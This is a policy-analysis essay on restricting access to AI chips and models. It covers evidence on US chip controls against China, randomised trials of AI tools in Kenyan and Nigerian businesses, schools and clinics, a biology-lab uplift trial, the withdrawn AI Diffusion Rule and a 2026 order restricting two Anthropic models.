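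A firm that pays to recreate a part it used to import may produce a real invention and still be worse off. Chen's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, in the South China Morning Post, describes a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies in which sanctions raised R&D investment by 52.9% but also made innovation considerably more expensive.

There is therefore fairly good evidence, at least for product controls, that denial speeds up innovation as measured by patents in the restricted technology. The evidence that it leads to better products or higher productivity is much weaker. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the research on the 2007 rule as a warning that export controls may backfire. But the underlying study, which Wen co-wrote, leaves open whether the extra research led to lasting technological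 progress or much higher productivity.

### Chip controls since October 2022

The controls of October 2022 cover chip-making equipment as well as advanced chips. They limit a developer's computing power. The number of arithmetic operations available for a training run is

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the maximum speed of each, $u$ is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and $t$ is the length of the run. A developer whose chips are half as fast can match a rival by using twice as many or training for twice as long, but both add to the cost. It can also use its chips more efficiently or find a training method that needs fewer operations. Controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for such methods. If they publish what they find, however, American developers can apply it to a larger supply of chips.

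Controls on chip-making equipment are meant to stop China from replacing the foreign chips with its own. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, examined monthly trade data and found that US controls on specific products reduced American chip exports, while exports of chip-making equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. This suggests that Chinese manufacturers found other foreign suppliers, which the importers affected by the 2007 rule largely failed to do. But the value of the equipment sold does not show whether it could make chips as good as the ones withheld.

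Controls on named firms have also hurt domestic supply. Cao and colleagues report that the 2019 listing of Huawei and its chip-design arm, HiSilicon, cut off access to newer chips from leading manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung, and that both companies lost market share. A Chinese company may therefore be able to design an advanced chip but have no factory that can mass-produce it.

A study that counted only chip sales to China would miss the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that this is a quarter of their total, which would make the total a third larger than the capacity inside China. The new US rule on remote access could reduce rented capacity even if chip sales to China did not change.

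*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study that found no impact of recent semiconductor controls on innovation. The paper is about whether the controls damage the American chip industry, so it is not evidence that Chinese developers were unaffected.

### What the success of Chinese models can show

Critics of the chip controls point to strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3 as proof that the policy has failed or even helped China. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers still trail the leading American ones and have delayed some releases. Both arguments lack an estimate of how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

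Let $G$ be the number of months by which a Chinese model trails the frontier, and $G_0$ the number by which it would have trailed without the controls. The effect of the controls is

$$G - G_0$$

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, $G$, was about eight months. If the lag without controls, $G_0$, would have been two months, the controls set the model back by six months, but if it would have been twelve, they moved the model forward by four. Nobody can observe $G_0$, so CAISI's estimate can't show whether the controls slowed the model's development or sped it up.

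Comparing Chinese models before and after October 2022 does not isolate the effect of the export controls. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began, and companies in many countries then invested heavily in language models. Chinese developers might have made rapid progress in those years with or without the controls. They could also learn from American models, by distillation or by reading published research, and that progress would be due more to continued access than to the restrictions.

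A comparison country is hard to find too, since only the United States has an AI industry like China's. Researchers could instead compare Chinese developers that had large stocks of advanced chips before the controls with developers that had few, but firms with large stocks probably also had more money and better engineers. Researchers could also compare branches of AI that need a great deal of computing power with branches that need little. If the controls slow progress, Chinese work should have fallen behind more in the first group than in the second after 2022. This test would exaggerate the harm to Chinese AI as a whole if a shortage of chips led researchers to move from the first group to the second.

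## Randomised trials of access to AI

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets an AI tool. The groups with and without it differ only by chance at the start, so a later gap between them is evidence of the tool's effect. No such comparison is available for the chip controls, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be today without them. The trials in this section directly concern access to AI models, and most took place in Kenya and Nigeria, which are adopting countries.

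### From a trial to a restriction

If students with an AI tutor score higher than students without one, a country that lost the tutor might expect its scores to fall by the same amount. But a trial and a restriction involve different comparisons. Let $Y$ be the average outcome. A trial usually measures

$$Y(\text{model and support}) - Y(\text{no model})$$

where support means the training, supervision or equipment that comes with the model. The loss from a restriction is closer to

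$$Y(\text{model}) - Y(\text{best substitute})$$

because most users get little support, and people who lose one model can often switch to another. Both differences usually make the trial's estimate larger than the loss.

Losing a tool can also hurt people more than never having had it, if they have stopped practising the work themselves. The data on Italian developers who lost ChatGPT reflect this effect, but most trials do not measure it because their control groups never had the tool.

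A national restriction also affects competitors. Suppose a shopkeeper with an AI adviser gains ten customers, all from a neighbouring shop without one. A trial would record a gain, even though the country as a whole gains nothing and would lose nothing from a ban covering both shops. For an exporter, a trial would instead understate the harm from a restriction, because foreign rivals keep the tool. A restriction may also let the remaining suppliers raise their prices. Trials with a few hundred participants are too small to reveal such effects.

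### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month study of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which a random selection got a business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to ICTworks (2024), the adviser answered questions over WhatsApp, and the control group received a standard business guide. The trial therefore compared AI advice with ordinary written advice.

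The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that were doing well may have done over 15% better. Entrepreneurs in both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

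Taken literally, these figures mean a ban on the adviser would have helped the weaker businesses and hurt the stronger ones. The subgroup results are less certain than the overall result because each is based on fewer businesses. The trial still gives reason to doubt that losing access lowers everyone's income.

### Tutoring in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary students, typically 15 years old, attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot running on GPT-4. Teachers kept the students on task and gave them prepared prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of just supplying answers.

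About half of the eligible students volunteered, and a computerised lottery put 657 of them in the programme and 671 in the control group. At the end both groups sat a pencil-and-paper test, so the results measure what students could do without the chatbot. Those who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall and 0.24 higher in English. (In a normal distribution, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.) The lottery winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

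San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank, in a review also titled *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, and reproduced every table and figure. This rules out mistakes in the calculations, but the design still has at least two weaknesses.

Students in the programme attended 72% of their sessions on average, or about 13 hours of additional supervised English, while the control group had no extra sessions. Some of the gain could have come from the time, the teachers or the computers. Researchers would have had to give the control group the same hours with a textbook to isolate the effect of the model.

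Many students also missed the final test, which 64% of the programme group took, compared with 50% of the control group. If the extra test-takers were unusually able or motivated, the results would overstate the programme's effect. De Simone and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds and report that the effect stayed positive and significant. However, a rough calculation suggests the effect could disappear. Equalising the response rates would mean dropping about 22% of the programme group's test-takers. If those were the top scorers and scores followed a bell curve, the group's average would fall by about 0.38 standard deviations, more than the entire estimated effect. That is unlikely, especially as the two groups had similar marks beforehand, but the dropout makes the estimate more uncertain than the published margins of error suggest.

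De Simone and colleagues also project that a full school year of the programme would raise scores by between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. The projection assumes that every additional session helps as much as the first twelve did. A gain that large would be extraordinary, since a review they cite found a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across education trials in low- and middle-income countries.

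Other trials suggest that the effect on learning depends heavily on how students use a model. De Simone and colleagues describe a trial in Ghana in which pupils used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations. In a trial in Türkiye, a chatbot harmed later learning when students relied on it too heavily, while a version with prompts designed to protect learning did better. A ban could therefore raise or lower learning, depending on how students would have used the model.

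### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship and often have no senior doctor to consult. AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

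*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the AI tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
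|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then got clinicians to act on more of the alerts by appointing enthusiastic users as coaches and showing clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes, so independent confirmation was important.

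A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a harder test because it followed patients. Researchers from a Kenyan medical research programme led the trial, and some of the paper's authors were Penda staff. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer, a missed diagnosis or death.

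Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher. That range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures but not a smaller benefit.

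In both Penda trials, clinicians with access to AI wrote better notes, and in the 2026 trial their documented treatment plans were also more appropriate. Notes are an imperfect guide to care because a clinician who writes more can look more careful without treating the patient differently. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors would be hard to detect in their outcomes within two weeks. The 2026 trial added no coaching or incentives, so its results are closer to what clinics would get from the model alone.

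Running the model cost about four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, although the researchers chose to examine costs only after the trial. If a clinic lost the tool, its spending on antibiotics might therefore rise by slightly more than it saved on computing.

### Medical errors and safety

An AI model can affect patient safety both by preventing medical errors and by causing them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, counted both effects for an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The study was not a randomised trial, because clinicians decided when to ask for advice.

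The reviewers found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' original notes. They judged that the tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and that clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of them. In 118 cases, the tool helped to reduce or remove a risk in the original notes. Withholding it would have prevented 67 new risks but left 118 existing ones in place, though a minor dosing problem counts the same as a missed emergency in these totals. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

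Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice, while only 22% of the original notes with a safety concern became safer. In the randomised trial, doctors examined 1,000 of the newer version's red alerts and rated about 4% of them as unsafe or somewhat unsafe. They also thought clinicians had responded wrongly to 72% of the alerts. Much of the possible safety gain therefore depends on whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. None of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths recorded in the trial was attributed to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

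### Did these tools need a frontier model?

None of the African trials compared a frontier model with an older one, so whether a frontier model was needed can only be inferred from what each task required. The Nigerian students used GPT-4, which was then more than a year old, for school English. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians needed answers within seconds, and designed the tool to allow switching to another model. Some of Penda's earlier progress had required no language model. Korom and colleagues report that compliance with treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year after Penda introduced simple rule-based reminders alongside other improvements.

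In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with the best models of September 2025. Those models were more than a year newer than GPT-4o. A restriction that covered only the latest American models would therefore probably have done these students and patients little harm, as long as their schools and clinics could run or rent a good open-weight model. A clinic would first have to test the substitute on local cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) did this for five models, including DeepSeek-R1, using 507 Kenyan clinical scenarios.

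It is less clear whether a better model would have helped the struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs. A newer model might have given advice that was harder to misapply, but they had trouble choosing which advice to act on.

These results do not apply to work that older models could not do, such as a software company's long programming tasks.

### Misuse: a trial in a biology laboratory

One argument for restricting access is that AI models could help people without scientific training to make biological weapons. Models score well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore observed 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, as they worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The tasks stand in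 for the skills needed to make a virus.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally screen dangerous requests, were switched off, so the trial tested models with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get.

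Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the 95% range for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%.

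Other results point to a modest benefit. In one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis only after low completion rates had made the planned one uninformative, so it deserves less weight.

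The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Restricting mid-2025 models would probably have made only a small difference to novices like these, who still had the rest of the internet. The trial provides no direct evidence about trained scientists or organised groups, and developers have since released much more capable models. Even a modest increase in success could matter if the resulting harm were catastrophic.

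### What else limits the benefit

A restriction takes away only the benefits that people could otherwise have had. If a share $s$ of the population would use a model well enough to gain $g$ each, the average national gain is

$$s \times g$$

and trials estimate only $g$. De Simone and colleagues chose schools that already had computer labs. If, to take an invented figure, one Nigerian student in ten could attend such a programme, the English gain of 0.24 standard deviations would shrink to a national average of about 0.02.

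Even in the chosen schools, power cuts and internet failures were common. Many students had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks, and some from poorer homes had little or no experience with computers before the sessions. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, but its tool still became slow when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rewrite part of it. Clinics that keep paper records would have to make much larger changes before they could use such a tool, and until then a block on GPT-4o would not affect them.

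AI use is also very uneven between countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. It also cites Microsoft research showing that AI use spread about twice as fast in the richer Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. Many countries with low use are not blocked by AI companies, so low use in a blocked country is weak evidence that the block caused it.

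Daepp and Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024. Users in poorer countries tended to use the chatbot more for schoolwork, while those in richer countries used it more for leisure. This makes the education trials especially relevant to poor countries. However, the pattern may partly reflect who adopted the chatbot first, or which other chatbots wealthier people preferred. Using a chatbot for schoolwork also does not mean that a student learned from it.

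Language is another obstacle. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know it. On a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, 15 models averaged 64.6% in languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in African languages. Users rarely wrote in a language other than English unless the models scored about 65% or more in it. Speakers of the languages that models handle best also tend to be richer and better connected, so the test scores may not fully explain this pattern. Models have also improved since 2024. But where a model barely works in the local language, a restriction mostly affects people who know English, who are often better educated.

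Skills influence who gains among those with access. In both Kenya's business trial and Nigeria's tutoring trial, people who had done better beforehand benefited more. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) found in a worldwide randomised experiment that AI feedback led scientists to make substantial revisions to their manuscripts, with stronger effects for authors with linguistic or professional disadvantages. The difference may be because the scientists received a finished critique, whereas the entrepreneurs had to think of questions and judge the answers. Losing ready-made feedback could therefore widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, while losing an open-ended chatbot could narrow it.

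## The AI Diffusion Rule and the dispute over who should have access

In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed how many advanced AI chips each country could import and where companies could store the most capable models. Most of the rule concerned chips, so it is mainly useful as a comparison for restrictions on access to AI models, though one part restricted model weights directly. The government withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, but the argument over it set out most of the positions that governments now take on who should have access.

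### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but exempted some destinations and buyers. It also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on AI model weights. BIS argued that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and that thieves could instantly copy stolen weights to anywhere in the world.

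| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | Local companies generally needed no licence if they certified that they met the conditions | Local companies needed no licence if they stored the weights securely |
| Most other countries | BIS would approve licences up to a national allowance, then refuse them | BIS would normally refuse a licence, but companies based in partner countries could store weights there |
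| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a licence | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion (the transfer of goods to forbidden users) and because their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, fell into the middle group with India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Haiti and Zimbabwe.

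### Limits on chips

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, which Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Individual customers could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

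If a government promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests, BIS could raise the country's allowance by up to 100%. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user", with a limit separate from the country's allowance, by accepting security requirements and disclosing its ties to arms-embargoed countries. For a validated company from the middle group, this limit started at 633 million TPP per country in early 2025 and rose to 5,064 million in 2027. The 2027 limit was about 6.4 times the ordinary allowance for an entire country. BIS set the company limits to keep each company's computing clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

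Validated companies from the United States and partner countries could build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They could place at most 25% of their AI computing power outside this group of countries, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The ordinary allowance would probably not have limited most adopting countries. At around $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion, far more than a country like Kenya was likely to spend. The allowance mattered more to countries such as Malaysia that wanted to sell computing power to foreign customers.

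### Limits on model weights

The control on weights applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training took at least $10^{26}$ operations. It also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. China's 2026 draft would instead control open weights above the same threshold.

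BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. An attacker who could download an equally good model would have no reason to steal the closed one. The control would have covered fewer closed models each time a developer anywhere released a stronger open-weight model.

BIS placed no new limits on people who used American models through apps or APIs. The Nairobi clinics could have kept using GPT-4o, and a Kenyan start-up could have built its product on Claude. For most users in the middle group, the rule's effects would have been indirect, such as slower or more expensive service if companies built fewer data centres nearby.

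### Withdrawal and the American export programme

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It ordered officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. A copy from July 2025, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), lists no country that had earned a larger allowance.

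President Trump then ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists the five parts of a full package: hardware, data systems, models, security measures and industry-specific applications. The government now calls AI "super intelligence", so the scheme is officially called the American SI Exports Program.

Companies formed consortia to offer these packages and submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026. In November the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*) and Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The winners get help with marketing, financing and export licences, but no contracts. From 30 November, companies could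 also apply as a group formed for a single foreign deal, without having to offer a full package.

### The position at the end of 2026

The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the same week that it announced the consortia. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The US government had already restricted two named Anthropic models through a separate order in June.

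Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

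Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face a broader licence requirement because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the government may add more countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

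The policy may change again. WilmerHale describes a split within the US government over whether to issue the rule, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### What a withdrawn rule can show

The Diffusion Rule produced almost no evidence about development or safety because no country reached its allowance and BIS never refused a licence under it. A before-and-after comparison of Brazilian output or cyberattacks in 2025 would measure the effects of other events. At most, researchers could study how people reacted to the prospect of the rule during the four months between its publication and withdrawal.

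Share prices are one possible source. An event study estimates how far a company's return on a given day departed from what its usual relationship with the market would predict:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{a}_i + \hat{b}_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the market's return that day, and $AR_{it}$ is the abnormal return. The coefficients $\hat{a}_i$ and $\hat{b}_i$ are estimated from data for an earlier period.

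Suppose enforcement would have reduced a data-centre company's value by $L$ per cent, and investors put the probability of enforcement at $p$. Withdrawal would then raise the share price by about

$$p \times L$$

A rise of 2% would imply a loss of 4% from enforcement if investors had put the probability of enforcement, $p$, at 50%, but a loss of 10% if they had put it at 20%. Researchers do not know $p$. It may have been low from the start, since BIS published the rule only days before a new president took office. Withdrawal also left some risk of new limits, given the promise of a replacement.

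Other news would also distort the estimate. The United States and China announced a truce in their tariff war on 12 May 2025, the day before the withdrawal, and Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to the Saudi company Humain on 13 May. Reports that the rule would be withdrawn had appeared several days earlier. Comparing data-centre companies in the middle group with similar ones in partner countries would remove some of the distortion. But the direction of the effect is uncertain, because a company in a capped country that already owned many chips might have gained from a limit on its rivals' imports.

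Researchers could also look for the rule's effects in investment announcements. Portugal was in the middle group and neighbouring Spain was a partner, although both are in the EU and share much of its law. If planned data-centre investment fell in Portugal relative to Spain between January and May 2025, then recovered, the rule may have delayed projects. But four months is a short period, and one large project could dominate the data. If researchers found no difference, investors may just have expected the rule not to last.

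The November 2026 rule should yield better evidence because it took effect. Researchers could compare American-owned and locally owned data centres in Malaysia before and after 19 November, but this would overstate the loss of investment if American owners took over business that local owners lost. For example, if local investment fell by 20 units and American investment rose by 20, the difference-in-differences estimate would be −40 units, although total investment had not changed. Even an accurate estimate for investment would not measure the effect on people who use AI models online.

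### Deny rivals the strongest systems

Both the Biden and Trump administrations have wanted to keep the strongest AI systems from China and other rivals. Anthropic likewise refuses to sell its models to Chinese-owned companies. This policy depends on the claim that rivals cannot soon obtain equally capable systems elsewhere. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that rivals without the weights of such systems would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own.

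A Chinese model that matched the best American ones without controlled chips or distillation would be strong evidence against this claim. If it were also open-weight, restricting access would no longer protect much. BIS accepted this reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

Critics say that controls encourage rivals to invent substitutes. Supporters can answer that the Chinese importers restricted in 2007 filed more patents but did not clearly make better products, and that even a lead of a few months gives defenders time to fix software flaws. This answer is reasonable where the lead is used for defence, but it does not address the burden on countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which face licence requirements because of what others might do with the chips.

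### Spread American systems widely

When the Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule, Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries. The export programme is meant to persuade foreign buyers to choose American over Chinese technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. Some governments in the middle group agreed that limits would be self-defeating. On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said jointly that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits.

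This position assumes that buyers who cannot get American systems will turn to Chinese ones and then find it hard to switch back. If Chinese suppliers gained customers just as quickly where American systems were freely available, price or quality would be a better explanation than access rules. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so restrictions cannot be the whole explanation for this expansion. The difficulty of switching back also depends on the product, since a company can often switch to a different model within days, but replacing a data centre full of chips takes years.

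The main objection to wider exports is that they give rivals more opportunities to steal or rent American technology. The best reply is that Washington can set conditions for customers who buy American chips but not for those who buy from Huawei.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) raises a different concern, that the programme may merely approve deals companies would have made anyway. If so, the number of contracts signed by the 33 consortia would greatly overstate what the programme achieved. A better test would compare their sales with those of similar applicants that the department turned down, though the department presumably chose the stronger bids.

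### Give trusted partners conditional access

The Biden administration held that countries and companies should get more chips if they accepted more safeguards. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as an attempt to balance several competing aims, including stopping chips from reaching China through third countries.

This works only if buyers value American chips enough to accept the conditions, and if the conditions prevent diversion. If few buyers had applied for validated status, that would have counted against the first assumption. Chips leaking from validated data centres as often as from others would have cast doubt on the second. The rule was withdrawn too early to test either. Malaysia is now taking its own step towards closer oversight. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use,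 according to The Vanguard USA.

The best-known criticism of the rule is the Trump administration's complaint about "second-tier status". Defenders can reply that a country could raise its allowance by giving assurances, and that its residents could still use American models online. They can also point out that the Trump administration now sorts countries itself. Holland & Knight notes that the administration's licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates exempts transactions involving only preapproved entities, which is a form of conditional access. These replies do not fully answer the complaint, because Washington still sets the conditions and can change them.

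### Build national capacity

Some adopting countries would rather not depend on others' permission to use AI. In February 2025, when India was in the rule's middle group, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the AI Action Summit in Paris that India was building its own large language model to suit its diversity and pooling computing power for start-ups and researchers.

The case for doing this resembles the case for insurance. Let $q$ be the probability that foreign suppliers cut a country off in a given year, $L$ the loss that a local alternative would prevent in such a year, and $K$ its yearly cost, minus any benefits it brings in normal years. The alternative is worth its cost if

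$$qL > K$$

If, in an invented example, a local alternative costs 0.05% of national output a year and would prevent a loss of 1% during a cut-off, it is worth its cost only if the yearly probability of a cut-off is above 5%. Washington has changed its rules often enough since January 2025 to make the risk hard to dismiss, but most of those changes concerned chips and did not affect online access. The case for a local model would be weaker after many years without a cut-off, or with evidence that people ignored it even when they lost a foreign one.

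Critics, including Woodward and Rogoyski, object that few countries can afford to train a frontier model. Supporters can reply that an open-weight model, run and adapted locally, would probably be good enough for tasks such as school tutoring. Running and adapting one still requires chips, and an Indonesian company now needs an American licence to import the most advanced ones. But a model already running on a country's own machines will keep working if the next shipment does not arrive.

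## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule would have left people free to use American models online, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. They directly concern access to frontier models, but their effects are hard to measure because they affected every country at once.

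### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models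 stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the list includes more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

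He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter filter, which passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to pay for it separately.

In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 without an export control order. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, OpenAI restricted the release at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to officials choosing who gets access. The law firm Mayer Brown describes what appears to be the same release without naming the company. It says the developer gave its new models to a small group of partners on 26 June, told the government who they were, and said it expected wider availability within weeks.

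### The disputed reasons

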